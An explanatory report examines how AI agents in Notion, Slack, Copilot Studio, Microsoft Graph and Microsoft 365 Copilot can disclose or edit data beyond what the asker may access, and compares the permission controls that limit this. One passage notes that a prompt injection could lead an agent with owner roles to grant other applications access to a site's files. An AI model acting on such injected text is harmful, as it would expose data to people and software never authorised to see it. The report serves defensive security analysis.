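An agent with its own access can tell people things they aren't allowed to look up, even if it makes no mistake and nobody attacks it. In Notion's example, a finance team creates an agent called BudgetBot to answer questions about spending, and gives it access to private pages with budget templates, approval workflows and spending guidelines. The team then shares BudgetBot with the heads of other departments at the "Can view and interact" level. The department heads can't open the pages, but they can ask BudgetBot for anything from a quick summary to the full text of a document.

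Sharing BudgetBot with a lead therefore reveals about as much as giving that lead view access to every page the agent can read. The finance team could instruct BudgetBot to discuss only the asker's own department, but the model might not follow that instruction. Notion intends agents to work this way so that they can "coordinate work across permission boundaries" and the leads can make decisions without access to every finance page.

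### What a lead can learn and change

Suppose Lena runs the marketing department and can use BudgetBot. If the finance team gave BudgetBot edit access, she can have it change pages that she can't open herself. She might ask it to raise a department's unapproved spending limit from $5,000 to $50,000. Notion makes agents get an owner's confirmation before risky actions, but it isn't clear that changing one figure would count as risky. BudgetBot only has to answer questions, so view access would be enough.

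Row permissions, which control who can see which rows of a database, can make the same problem harder to notice. For example, a database might hold 600 spending requests from 12 departments, with each department's lead able to see only their own department's 50 rows. Notion states that a Custom Agent still answers with its own access. If BudgetBot can see all 600 rows, Lena can ask it what the legal department pays its outside lawyers. The finance team could easily miss this because Lena can already open the database.

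After Lena is removed from a page, she can still learn what is in it by asking BudgetBot, which keeps its own access. In Notion, the finance team can either remove the page from BudgetBot, so that it can't use the page to answer any lead, or remove Lena from BudgetBot, so that she can't ask it about any of the pages. If Lena also has access through a group, they must remove that access too.

Neither remedy affects what BudgetBot has already written elsewhere. Workspace guests normally can't question an agent, but in Notion they can read its output on pages they can open, and their edits can trigger an agent that someone has already configured. If BudgetBot writes a summary to a shared page whenever a shared database changes, a guest could trigger the summary and then read it.

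A page's share menu therefore doesn't show everyone who can learn its contents. If the menu lists three finance employees and BudgetBot, and 12 leads can use BudgetBot, then 15 people can learn what the page contains. An auditor would also have to look up the users of every agent on the list.

### Replies in a Slack channel

Anyone in a Slack channel can see what an agent posts there, as Notion's *Custom Agents* points out. Suppose the finance director asks BudgetBot about next year's marketing budget in a channel with 40 members, most of whom can't open the budget page. Even the overlap rule would allow the reply, because it checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the people reading. To prevent the leak, the software would have to limit BudgetBot to pages that all 40 members can open. Each new member could shrink that set, and could probably read the old replies too.

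Information can also leak out of a private channel, because everyone who can use an agent can see its output, including people outside the channel. If the finance team invites BudgetBot to its private channel, Lena may be able to learn what the team discussed there. Notion promises that agents respect Slack's channel permissions, but those permissions control which channels the agent can access, not who can question it afterwards. Notion recommends that anyone in doubt share the agent with fewer people and limit its channels.

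Slack's *Agent design* tells developers to consider who is in the channel and to send private information only through direct messages, private channels or ephemeral messages (visible to only one person). A private channel doesn't help much if its members have different access.

Atlassian, which makes the Confluence document system, has administrators create a bot account whose permissions determine what its Rovo agent can use in public channels. noreen.magsumbol (2025), in *My agent is not able to reply using the knowledge base*, complained that Rovo could answer from Confluence pages inside Atlassian's products but not in Slack. Alex Gallien of Atlassian suspected that the bot account's permissions were the cause, and advised giving the account access only to information that anyone in the organisation may see. This prevents the agent from revealing restricted information in Slack, but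 also makes it less useful there.

Anthropic has Claude use its own service credentials in channels and the user's account in direct messages. By default, anyone in a connected workspace can call Claude in a channel, so an administrator who connects a private database to Claude for use in channels may give the whole workspace access to that database.

### BudgetBot under the three access rules

The table assumes that a lead asks in a private chat and can't open any of the finance team's pages.

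| Rule | What a lead can learn from the private pages | What the agent can still do | Scheduled run with no user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as the user | Nothing | Anything the lead could do, including work unrelated to budgets | Fails unless it uses somebody's stored account |
| Own access | Anything in them | Answer every lead's questions, and edit pages if it has edit access | Works |
| Overlap rule | Nothing | Answer finance staff, who can open the pages anyway | Fails unless somebody stands in for the user |

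The overlap rule prevents the leak in a private chat, but it also stops BudgetBot from answering the people it was meant to help.

With the database of spending requests, the failure would be harder to notice. If Lena asks for the company's total spending, BudgetBot can add up only her department's 50 rows and may present the result as the total for all 600. Slack advises that an agent tell the user when it lacks the context for an answer, which would at least warn Lena.

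The finance team could instead write a separate page containing only what the leads are allowed to know. A person would then decide what to disclose, but someone would also have to keep the page up to date, which is the kind of work companies want agents to do.

### Agents that use their maker's credentials

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who builds an agent (its "maker") can have it sign in to other services with either the current user's account or the maker's own. Microsoft warns that if the agent uses the maker's account, users might retrieve data or take actions that only the maker has permission for.

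Like BudgetBot, an agent that uses its maker's credentials can give its users more access than they have themselves. But through each connected tool, it can reach whatever both the tool and the maker's account allow, without anyone having chosen those resources one at a time. It presumably also gains access whenever the maker does, whereas a Notion agent inherits no access from its creator. If a finance director built BudgetBot with maker credentials, the leads might also be able to ask it about payroll.

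Makers have an understandable reason to do this. Like Notion's finance team, Duffy (2026) wanted colleagues to get answers without having to give each of them access to the underlying system. Writing on Microsoft's support forum, he said he wanted them to use his own read-only access to ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. He dismissed an earlier reply from Microsoft's side as wrong and reported that switching the tool to maker-provided credentials worked.

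Microsoft (2026) lists maker credentials among ten common agent misconfigurations. Makers may use them for convenience during testing and then publish the agent without changing them. Microsoft describes maker credentials as the default for "certain tools", but also says that Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who switch to their own. Makers can choose either option unless an administrator removes one.

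Administrators can block maker credentials for every agent in an environment at once. An environment is a separately managed area for agents and their data. Microsoft scheduled the general release of this control for 25 August 2026, with the block off by default, according to a notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft warns that turning the block on will make scheduled and background runs fail because no user is there to sign in, the problem in the last column of the table.

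Microsoft has also planned a narrower check that would stop people from sharing an agent that relies on unsafe credentials, such as its maker's. Makers could presumably still use such an agent, which wouldn't give anyone extra access. Microsoft planned a public preview for July 2026 and general availability for September, and itelio gives 24 July as the preview date. Microsoft (2026) listed the check as "In development" in a roadmap entry published on 1 July and doesn't appear to have confirmed its release since, so companies can't assume that it protects them yet.

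If the check works as described, people like Duffy will need another way to share an agent. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, explains that agents that require each user's own connection can work for the maker but fail for colleagues. He suggests using a service principal (an identity for an application) or a shared connection that belongs to no individual. Users could still learn more than their own accounts allow, but an administrator could choose the shared identity's permissions instead of giving the agent one employee's.

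In November, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* described agents that have their own Microsoft 365 accounts and that makers see as digital teammates. Microsoft evidently accepts agents having their own access but objects to them borrowing a person's. The same post warns that an agent with legitimate access to information can still disclose it inappropriately.

### Warnings and visible settings

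When someone shares a Custom Agent, Notion shows which sensitive resources the agent can access and asks for confirmation. The warning covers private pages, email and calendar data, outside integrations, and all pages shared with everyone in the workspace. The finance team would see this warning before giving BudgetBot to the leads.

However, the warning appears to the person sharing the agent, who may not own the pages. Notion describes it only as part of sharing, so if a finance employee adds a page of salaries after the leads already have BudgetBot, there may be no second warning. Notion's list of triggers doesn't include databases with row permissions. Notion hasn't published how often people see a warning and decide not to share.

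The leads can also read BudgetBot's settings, which list the pages it can read. A lead who notices the salary page can tell the finance team, but a curious lead can use the list to work out what to ask. Notion says that people without access to a Slack channel shouldn't see its name in an agent's configuration, but doesn't say the same about the titles of private pages. Lena could learn of possible job cuts just by seeing a title such as "Marketing redundancies 2027".

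An agent's visible settings don't always show its exact permissions. Gomez examined three agents in Copilot Studio that appeared on screen to have the same tool, but the exported configuration showed that each could use different functions of it. The sales agent, for example, couldn't call the credit functions.

### Should an agent ever exceed the person asking?

Notion sees Custom Agents as specialised team members with their own access. A finance employee similarly answers department leads' questions using documents the leads can't open, and nobody considers this a leak. But the employee can decide what to leave out, and may wonder why someone in marketing wants to know about legal fees. BudgetBot relies on the model's judgement to decide what to leave out, and Notion's own engineers did not want to rely on that judgement for safety. Notion's software controls which pages BudgetBot can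 read, but not which facts from them it tells each lead.

Slack takes the opposite position, that an agent shouldn't read or use anything the person invoking it couldn't access on their own. The owner of a page can then rely on the page's permissions without tracking who uses which agent.

In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief at the data company Immuta, argues for even tighter limits. He says an agent shouldn't automatically receive all of its user's privileges, because it may find ways to use them that a person wouldn't. This is an argument against letting the agent act as the user, and the overlap rule can address it if the agent's own grants are narrow. Scott also warns that a log showing only that a service account read sensitive data doesn't show who authorised the access. An agent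 with its own access therefore needs a record of who asked as well as what it read.

The disagreement depends partly on what a page permission is for. The finance team may have kept its budget templates private because nobody else needed to work on them, while payroll is private because other people must not know what it contains. The access records look the same, so the overlap rule treats both as secret. Own access leaves the decision to whoever adds the pages and shares the agent.

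In Notion, that person may have only view access to the page. They could already copy its text into a message, but that would share one version with the recipients. An agent keeps answering from the latest version, including to people who gain access to the agent later.

There is little evidence on how often this causes harm. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, says he has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity has a commercial interest in the problem, and Bargury gives no figures. He also doesn't separate cases where a shared agent used its own access from cases where an assistant found files that were already open to too many people.

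Giving BudgetBot its own access is reasonable if the finance team lets it view only pages and databases whose entire contents every lead may know. Payroll questions would need a separate agent with fewer users. The team should also keep BudgetBot from calling that agent, or the leads might get payroll answers through BudgetBot.

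## Microsoft's Selected permissions: one site, list or file at a time

If BudgetBot's finance team used Microsoft's cloud, its documents would probably be in SharePoint, where teams share files and lists, or OneDrive, where employees keep their own files. An agent can reach both through Microsoft Graph. Microsoft's Selected permissions let a company limit an application to particular sites, lists, folders or files. Microsoft designed them for applications in general, well before companies began to use AI agents.

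### From every site to a single file

Until February 2021, a company that wanted an application to read one SharePoint site without a user signed in had to let it read every site. The company could choose a level of access, such as reading or full control, but each level applied to its whole tenant, which is its area of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Controlling app access on a specific SharePoint site collections is now available* (2021) introduced Sites.Selected, a permission that by default gives an application no access to any site. An administrator then gives the application access to chosen site collections, each made up of a main site and any sites beneath it.

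Microsoft extended the permission slowly. In August 2022, Microsoft's *Updates on controlling app specific access on specific SharePoint sites (Sites.Selected)* (2022) confirmed that it was generally available and announced that it worked with SharePoint's older programming interfaces, but it still covered only applications running without a user. In February 2024, Microsoft added the delegated mode, in which the application acts for a signed-in user (*SharePoint now supports delegated Sites.Selected authentication*, 2024).

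Three narrower scopes followed in early April 2024, according to *Making SharePoint Online even more secure* (Kinga, 2024). They were still in beta that August and were available as a preview in the main version of Graph by 9 December.

| Scope | What the company can select |
|---|---|
| Sites.Selected | A site collection |
| Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected | A list or document library |
| ListItems.SelectedOperations.Selected | List items, files or folders |
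| Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Files, or folders in a document library |

A SharePoint list is a table of records, and a document library is a list whose records are files, so files are one kind of list item. BudgetBot could read a budget template with only the Files scope, but it would need the ListItems scope to read one row in a list of spending requests.

None of these scopes lets a company grant access to "everything except payroll". As michev.info's *Granular permissions for working with files, list items and lists* points out, a company that wants to keep an application out of one site has to grant it access to every other site. With 1,000 sites, that means 999 grants, plus another for each new site, though the application can't access any site the company forgets to grant.

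### Three conditions for access

Suppose the finance team wants BudgetBot to read a document library called Budget Guidance. Microsoft requires three things:

1. An administrator consents to the Lists scope for BudgetBot in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.
2. Someone with sufficient permissions sends Graph a request that assigns BudgetBot a role on Budget Guidance.
3. BudgetBot presents a valid token that contains the Lists scope when it asks for a file.

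BudgetBot can't reach anything after the first step alone. The second step alone isn't enough either, because a role on the library has no effect in SharePoint if the token lacks the scope.

An application with Sites.Selected starts with no access, even to material that every employee can open. In *Sites.Selected and Everyone except external users*, christou (2021) hoped that an application with no grants could search content shared with the whole company. It couldn't, and christou concluded that somebody had to add the permissions explicitly. Sites.Selected has no equivalent of Notion's single switch for access to pages shared with everyone.

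On his blog, michev.info, Vasil Michev tested these permissions with Graph Explorer, Microsoft's tool for trying out requests, while signed in as a user with much wider access. After he gave the tool read access to one site, it could list the items there but couldn't delete anything. Most requests to another site failed with a "forbidden" error, and one returned an empty list. He then gave the tool access to a single file. Requests for other files returned "not found", even when the user could open them. Michev suspects that Microsoft chose this error to stop an application from discovering which files exist.

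Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* describes a similar result for an application acting without a user. The application had write access to a folder called Critical Info and could work with the files inside, but SharePoint hid the library's other folders and the site's other libraries.

### Roles and the stored record

Microsoft lists four roles. "Read" covers a resource's contents and its metadata, such as names and dates, and "write" adds the right to change both. "Owner" and "fullcontrol" are broader, but Microsoft says only that they represent the owner role and full control. Its 2024 announcement listed "manage" instead of "owner", so older instructions may not match the current list.

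Each grant is a record of the application, the resource and the role. BudgetBot's record would show that BudgetBot has read access to Budget Guidance. The record doesn't include a user, an expiry date or a purpose.

The record also doesn't specify whether a user must be present. If an administrator has consented to both the application and delegated versions of the scope, the same record works for both, and the application's token request determines which is used. BudgetBot's developer could therefore switch from the overlap rule to own access without anyone changing a grant. Microsoft advises administrators who want a user always present to consent only to the delegated version.

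### How Microsoft calculates access

Suppose the Budget Guidance library contains 60 files, and Lena, the head of marketing, can open 20 of them. BudgetBot has the read role on the library and no other grants. It requests read access to Travel Limits, a file in one of the library's folders.

SharePoint first checks the token to see whether BudgetBot is acting alone or for a user. It then looks for a BudgetBot record on Travel Limits or on the folder, library or site that contains it. It finds one on the library. The record's role is "read", which covers this request, so BudgetBot gets the file if it is acting alone.

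When BudgetBot acts for Lena, SharePoint also checks her permissions under the overlap rule, so BudgetBot can read Travel Limits only if that file is among her 20.

| Request | BudgetBot alone | BudgetBot acting for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the library that Lena can open | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a file in the library that is closed to Lena | Allowed | Refused |
| Edit a file in the library that Lena can edit | Refused | Refused |
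| Read a file in another library that Lena can open | Refused | Refused |

BudgetBot can therefore reach 60 files on its own and 20 when acting for Lena. The calculation applies to actions as well as files. In the third row, Lena can edit, but the agent's role is "read", so it can't edit for her.

A grant on a library covers the files inside it, including ones people add later. According to michev.info, a grant on a site also covers its child sites. If BudgetBot had the read role on the whole finance site and a colleague created a payroll site beneath it next month, BudgetBot could read that too.

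Consents also add up, because SharePoint applies every scope in the token, so adding a narrow scope does not limit a broad one. Garcia (2025), in *directory-level permissions for a MS Graph API registered app*, describes giving an application Sites.FullControl.All while trying to narrow its access from one site to one folder. If the application kept that permission, it had full control of every site in the company, although Garcia reported being unable to read or write in the folder.

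### Removing a grant

Suppose the finance team also gave BudgetBot the write role on two of the 60 files, and now decides that BudgetBot needs only those two. If an administrator deletes the library grant, BudgetBot loses access to the library and everything in it, including the two files. Microsoft states that this happens even if items have explicit permissions, and that the administrator can grant access to the items again afterwards.

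This is inconvenient, but the team will notice when BudgetBot stops working. If the file grants survived, an administrator who wanted to remove BudgetBot from the library completely might not notice that it could still edit two files.

Revoking a scope in Entra ID works differently. If BudgetBot has Sites.Selected with a grant on the finance site and the Lists scope with a separate grant on the Budget Guidance library, it can still access the library after an administrator revokes Sites.Selected. To remove all of BudgetBot's access, the administrator has to revoke every scope under which it still has a grant.

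Microsoft doesn't say that revocation deletes the records on sites and lists, so they probably remain. If another administrator consents to the same scope a year later, BudgetBot may regain access to libraries that nobody reviewed in the meantime. Deleting the records as well would prevent this.

### The cost of choosing single files

By default, a SharePoint file has the same permissions as the folder or library that contains it. Granting an application access to a single file breaks this inheritance. SharePoint then keeps a separate permission list for the file, so later changes to the library's permissions may not apply to it. Grants on lists, list items and folders also break inheritance, but grants on a site collection do not, because it is the top of the hierarchy.

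Microsoft allows up to 50,000 separate permission lists in a document library, but recommends fewer than 5,000 because more can slow the library down. If a company gives an agent access to 300 files in a folder individually, it creates 300 lists. Granting access to the whole folder creates only one, but the agent then also gets access to everything else in the folder, including anything colleagues add later.

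A single agent like BudgetBot is unlikely to reach these limits, but 50 agents that were each given access to 100 different files in the same library would use up the recommended 5,000. If they all needed the same 100 files, there would be only 100 separate permission lists, each with 50 agents on it. Files that people restrict for other reasons also count toward the same limits.

Microsoft doesn't let people break inheritance on a library with more than 100,000 items, so a company presumably can't give an agent access to that library alone. It would have to grant access to the whole site, which is too much, or to smaller folders and files in the library.

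### Who can assign a grant

To assign an application to a site, the caller needs Sites.FullControl.All, which gives full control of every site in the tenant. Microsoft says the requirement has to be this high because the caller can grant full control of a site. To set up an agent with very limited access, a company therefore needs a tool that can open every site. An attacker who took over that tool could grant access to any site to any application that has the Sites.Selected permission.

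Granting access within a site requires less permission. An application with Sites.Selected and the owner or fullcontrol role on a site can assign grants on the lists and files there, and one with either role on a list can assign grants on its items. In delegated mode, the user must also have the right to manage access. A company could use the powerful tool only for the first grant on each site, then use a weaker one for grants within it.

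An agent that only reads or edits documents therefore shouldn't have either of these roles. A prompt injection could lead it to give another application access to the site's files.

Microsoft says that consenting to a Selected scope delegates permission management to the resource's owners. In practice, an owner can't do much unless the company provides a suitable tool. A reader on michev.info asked whether site owners receive a request to accept or refuse, and Michev replied that there is no notification or approval. The same reader asked whether an ordinary user could grant an application read access to a file. Michev didn't think so, because he understood that only an administrator could add those permissions.

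Notion made nearly the opposite choice. Anyone who can view a page can let an agent view it, which is quick but allows careless grants. With Selected permissions, the finance team has to ask someone who may not know which budget files are sensitive. This probably reduces the number of grants, but it also gives a busy administrator a reason to grant access to the whole site to avoid being asked again.

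The process is also easy to get wrong. Microsoft called the first version "very developer focused", and no part of it is as simple as Notion's share menu. The field that identifies the application had one name in requests for sites and another in requests for files and folders. A reader on michev.info spent hours on an "Invalid request" error before discovering this. Others set up grants for applications that run without a user and still got "forbidden" errors. One of them got only one of two applications to work, then fixed the other by adding permissions without knowing which had helped. These individual reports don't show how often setup fails, but adding permissions until an error goes away can leave an application with more access than it needs.

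### Search that ignores the selection

People often ask an agent about a document without knowing where it is, so the agent has to search. Selected permissions fit search badly.

Jone (2026), in *Graph Search API returns all sites despite "Sites.Selected" App-Only permission*, described an application that was permitted to access only chosen sites. Ordinary requests for a list of sites returned either nothing or a site Jone had granted it access to. But a query to Microsoft's Search API returned 1,349 results, including sites Jone hadn't granted it access to. Jone found that the token's only Graph permission was Sites.Selected, so a forgotten broad permission doesn't explain the result.

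A moderator on Microsoft's forum, labelled as external staff, replied that this was expected. The moderator said that the Search API uses an index of the whole tenant and doesn't evaluate Sites.Selected when an application runs without a user, and that there is no supported way to make it do so.

Microsoft's documentation supports part of this explanation. *Search SharePoint content with application permissions* states that an application can search all the content in a company's SharePoint sites in one region. Microsoft also notes that a separate request, which finds sites by keyword, doesn't support the Sites.Selected application permission.

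The moderator's answer explains why Jone's results were unfiltered, but not why Graph accepted the query. A service should refuse a request that relies on a permission it doesn't support, and at least one other developer reported a refusal. In a comment on Microsoft's 2024 announcement, Michal Kubis wrote that the Search API didn't work with Sites.Selected alone and needed a broad permission such as Sites.Read.All. With both permissions, the application searched everywhere. Microsoft may have changed the service between the two reports, or the applications may have differed in a way that neither developer mentioned.

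Jone's results showed the names and addresses of sites, and a name like "Marketing redundancies 2027" would itself be a leak. The limits still applied to direct requests, and Jone didn't report a search for documents. If document searches also bypassed the limits, the leak would be more serious, because Microsoft's sample results for that kind of search include extracts from the text. Before anyone relies on the limits, an administrator can test a particular agent by searching for both sites and documents with the agent's own token.

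If search doesn't work with Sites.Selected, the agent is safe but less useful. The moderator suggested listing the contents of a library instead, which stays within Sites.Selected but doesn't allow a search of the full text. BudgetBot could manage this with 60 files, though probably not with 60,000. Office 365 for IT Pros adds that the application can't search for its own site either, so a developer may have to write the site's identifier into the code.

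A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MCP SharePoint in Agent Builder Does Not Function With Application-Only Sites.Selected Access*, describes the same difficulty with a ready-made connector. The connector worked with the developer's personal token. With an application token limited by Sites.Selected, it couldn't list files or search, although the same token worked when the developer sent requests by hand. The developer suspected that the connector required access to all sites. If so, anyone using it without a personal token faced the same choice that companies had before 2021.

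### Whether Microsoft's own agents use these scopes

Microsoft lets companies give agents their own identities through Entra Agent ID. These identities can hold delegated and application permissions for Graph, as other applications can, but Microsoft blocks a list of permissions that it considers too risky for agents. The list includes Files.Read.All, Sites.Read.All and Sites.FullControl.All, but not the Selected scopes. So a company can apparently use Selected scopes for an agent that works without a user, and it has fewer broad alternatives than it would with an ordinary application.

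That doesn't make every such agent null-first. Administrators can grant permissions to a blueprint, a template from which they create agents, and every agent made from it inherits them. If the blueprint has only a Selected scope, a new agent still needs a grant on a resource. If it has a permission that works as soon as an administrator consents, the new agent has access from the start. Companies may also assign agents the SharePoint Administrator role, which could give them far more power over SharePoint than the blocked permissions suggest.

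Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, supports both kinds of access. Microsoft says an unattended Foundry agent relies on its own roles and application permissions, which could include a Selected scope, while an attended one is also limited by what its user may access. But Work IQ, a tool that gives Foundry agents access to email, meetings and files, runs in the context of the signed-in user, so its access is limited by that user's permissions, not by a list of chosen sites.

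Microsoft's Agent 365, in preview in May 2026, includes agents with their own user identities. Microsoft states that these agents can access only what people share with them, so they are also null-first, but they gain access through ordinary sharing. A company can add an agent to a site as a member, as it would a new employee. Anyone can also give the agent material by uploading a file or forwarding an email, and the agent may later use that material when answering someone else. Microsoft describes this access as "persistent" and "accumulative". An administrator who checked only the Selected grants in Graph would not see any of this access.

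## Microsoft 365 Copilot: starting from everything the user can open

Unlike an application with Selected permissions, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, gets access without anyone choosing sites for it. Once an employee has a licence, Copilot can use any email, chat or file in Microsoft 365 for which the employee has what Microsoft calls "at least View permissions". It acts as the user, so it can reach all of U. Employees can press a button to stop it from using their work data, but Microsoft leaves that access on by default.

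Copilot doesn't give anyone access to a file they couldn't already open. But most people can open many files they have never heard of, and Copilot makes those much easier to find.

### How Copilot finds material for an answer

Suppose Lena, the head of marketing, asks Copilot how the company decides bonuses. Microsoft describes roughly these steps:

1. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph and an index of the company's content, using only material that Lena has permission to view.
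2. It adds what it finds to her question, which Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the longer prompt to a language model.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. Copilot consults Graph and the index again for "post-processing", then shows Lena the answer.

The permission check comes before the model receives any text, so the model doesn't have to judge what Lena may know, as BudgetBot's did.

The index stores text as vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email that praised a vendor's design work also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". So Lena can find a document without knowing its title, location or the words its author used.

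One part of the index covers text-based SharePoint files across the whole company. Another is personal to Lena and covers her mailbox and documents she has written, commented on or shared. Microsoft builds the index automatically. Administrators can exclude a SharePoint site from search but can't turn off semantic indexing.

### One forgotten document

In 2019, an HR manager listed every director's bonus in a Word document called Bonus Guidelines and saved it on a small site for that year's pay review. To avoid adding reviewers one at a time, he opened the site to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that includes all employees. He later left the company, and people stopped visiting the site.

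Lena could have opened the document at any time since then, but she didn't know it existed. An ordinary keyword search would have helped only if she had typed the right words and noticed the result. After the company buys Copilot, she asks how directors' bonuses compare, and Copilot finds the document by its meaning. Because Lena has permission to view it, Copilot is working as designed if it quotes the figures to her.

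The result would probably have been different if the manager had kept the site closed and created a link that worked for everyone in the company. Microsoft says that such a link doesn't add a document to the company-wide index. The document enters a person's own index only after that person opens the link. Counting company-wide links is a poor way to estimate what Copilot can find, because site-wide access exposes more.

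*Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, by Microsoft's Minasyan (2025), attributes most oversharing inside companies to settings rather than malice. It lists sites open to everyone, overly broad sharing defaults, and files whose permissions no longer match those of their site. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* adds people who change jobs and keep their old access "for a while".

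### Closing the document or hiding it

The company can take away Lena's access to Bonus Guidelines, or it can leave her access alone and keep Copilot from using the document.

| Remedy | Can Lena still open the document? | Can Copilot use it to answer her? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the site's permissions | No | No |
| Restricted site access, limited to HR | No | No |
| Restricted SharePoint Search, with the site left off the list | Yes | Only if she has used it, often visits the site or received it directly |
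| Restricted Content Discovery, after the 2026 change | Yes | Not through search |
| Encryption that lets her read but not copy | Yes | It can link to the document but not summarise it |

Only correcting the permissions removes the mistake itself. SharePoint's reports can show administrators how many people have access to each site, and administrators can then ask the site's owner to review who has access, but the pay review site no longer has an owner. Administrators can use another tool to find inactive and ownerless sites, which they can then archive. Archiving would help here because Microsoft doesn't include archived SharePoint data in the index.

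Microsoft also offers a weekly risk assessment, but according to Minasyan it covers the 100 most active sites by default, so it would almost certainly miss a site that nobody has visited for years. Administrators can run a custom assessment on other sites, but they would have to think to include this one.

Restricted site access is quicker. An administrator names up to ten groups, and Microsoft then lets people open the site's content only if they belong to one of those groups and also have permission to view it. If the administrator names only the HR group, Lena can't open Bonus Guidelines through the 2019 permission, which still exists, or through an old sharing link.

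Lena might still have seen the document's title in search results. On 15 July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Microsoft 365 search would also apply the restriction, with a rollout planned for late July. Collab365's *SharePoint can now lock sites to specific groups*, which summarizes Microsoft's documentation, reports that the restriction applies to Copilot too.

### From a list of allowed sites to a list of exceptions

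Restricted SharePoint Search is the closest Copilot has come to a null-first design. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), an independent analyst firm, Microsoft introduced it in April 2024 after some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information they hadn't properly restricted. The setting is off by default. An administrator who turns it on lists up to 100 sites, and company-wide search and Copilot leave out the rest.

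Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* illustrates the setting with a budgeting site that few employees know about and whose owner never set proper permissions. A marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from the site. After the administrator turns on the setting and leaves the site off the list, the same question returns nothing from it. With the setting on, the pay review site in Lena's company would have stayed hidden even if no administrator knew it existed.

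Copilot can still use some content from outside the listed sites. Listing a hub site, which connects several related sites, also admits all of those sites without counting them towards the 100. Copilot can still use a person's own OneDrive files, emails and chats. It can also use files from sites they visit often, files colleagues shared with them directly and files they have viewed or edited, up to the last 2,000 items across those three groups.

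Microsoft is now withdrawing the setting. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), published on 18 June, gave companies until 31 July to turn it on. The setting stops working on 31 January 2027, with no extensions. Microsoft won't convert existing lists into other controls, and warns that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. The retirement doesn't change anyone's permissions, as Topedia's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online* points out, and employees could already open the hidden files.

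Microsoft recommends Restricted Content Discovery as a replacement, but it requires administrators to choose which sites to hide and leaves everything else discoverable. A company that had allowed 100 of its 1,000 separate sites would have to hide the other 900, and then every new site, to reproduce that arrangement. A script could do this, but Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing the feature leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

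Restricted Content Discovery doesn't change permissions or remove files from the index, so a company's legal search tools still work. People can also search within a hidden site. The setting isn't available for OneDrive. Until this summer, it had an exception that let Copilot and company-wide search show people files they had recently used. Minasyan therefore overstated its effect in 2025 when he described it as blocking an entire site from Copilot "regardless of access permissions".

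On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the exception. Files that a person has recently viewed, edited or shared will no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search if they are on a hidden site. Copilot's buttons will also disappear from those sites. Microsoft first expected to finish in late July, but on 4 August it postponed this to late September. The change applies automatically, so a company that tested the setting in June should test it again.

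Copilot can still summarise a document that someone has open in Word, a second exception that the announcement doesn't mention. If Lena finds Bonus Guidelines by browsing the site, she may be able to open it and have Copilot summarise it.

### Labels that let people read but not copy

A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, "Confidential", and can also encrypt its contents. Encryption sets separate rights for viewing and copying text. According to Microsoft, Copilot won't summarise Bonus Guidelines for Lena if she can view it but not copy from it. Copilot may still give her a link, so she can open the document and read the bonuses herself.

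A company can also use a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from summarising files and emails that carry certain labels, whether or not those labels encrypt them. Copilot can still link to those files. Administrators could easily overlook that a label on a site doesn't pass to the files inside it. If they label the pay review site "Confidential", Bonus Guidelines remains unlabelled, so the policy doesn't cover it.

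These filters failed in January 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reported that Copilot Chat had summarised emails in people's Sent and Drafts folders despite labels and policies that should have prevented it. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January and began releasing a fix in February. Copilot acts as the user, so the bug presumably didn't show anyone a colleague's mailbox.

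Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the error was fixed, using a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This reply protected the email's text but confirmed that the project existed.

If a similar bug affected documents, a label on Bonus Guidelines would no longer stop Copilot from summarising it for Lena, because she still has permission to read it. If the company had removed that permission, Copilot couldn't summarise the document for her even with the bug.

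Hiding a file from Copilot also does little to stop other software from reading it. In May 2026, Microsoft asked Copilot and several other AI tools to summarise the same SharePoint files, and reported that some of the others didn't follow Microsoft's data loss prevention policies. Microsoft has an interest in that result because it competes with the companies behind those tools, but a rule written for Copilot plausibly doesn't restrict another company's product.

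### Editing becomes available by default

Copilot in SharePoint, a newer feature, can build pages, organise document libraries and edit files when a user asks. Companies used to have to opt in, but Microsoft's *Copilot in SharePoint will start rolling out to all tenants* (2026) announced on 15 May that the feature would appear automatically from mid-June for everyone with a Copilot licence unless their company or site had opted out. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* confirms the change and says that earlier opt-outs still apply.

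The feature is limited to what the user may already view or edit, but those permissions now determine what Copilot can change as well as what it can use in answers. If the HR manager gave everyone edit access to the pay review site in 2019, Lena could ask Copilot to reorganise the site's files. An administrator can prevent this by turning on Restricted Content Discovery for the site, which removes the feature there.

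OneDrive on the web is following the same pattern. Microsoft's *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web* announced an opt-out preview from 24 August 2026, under the same company-wide controls, and a general release in late December. Companies that checked their permissions before buying Copilot did so when the product could do less.

### How common is oversharing?

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they introduce Copilot, but gives no figure. Most published figures come from companies that sell data security products.

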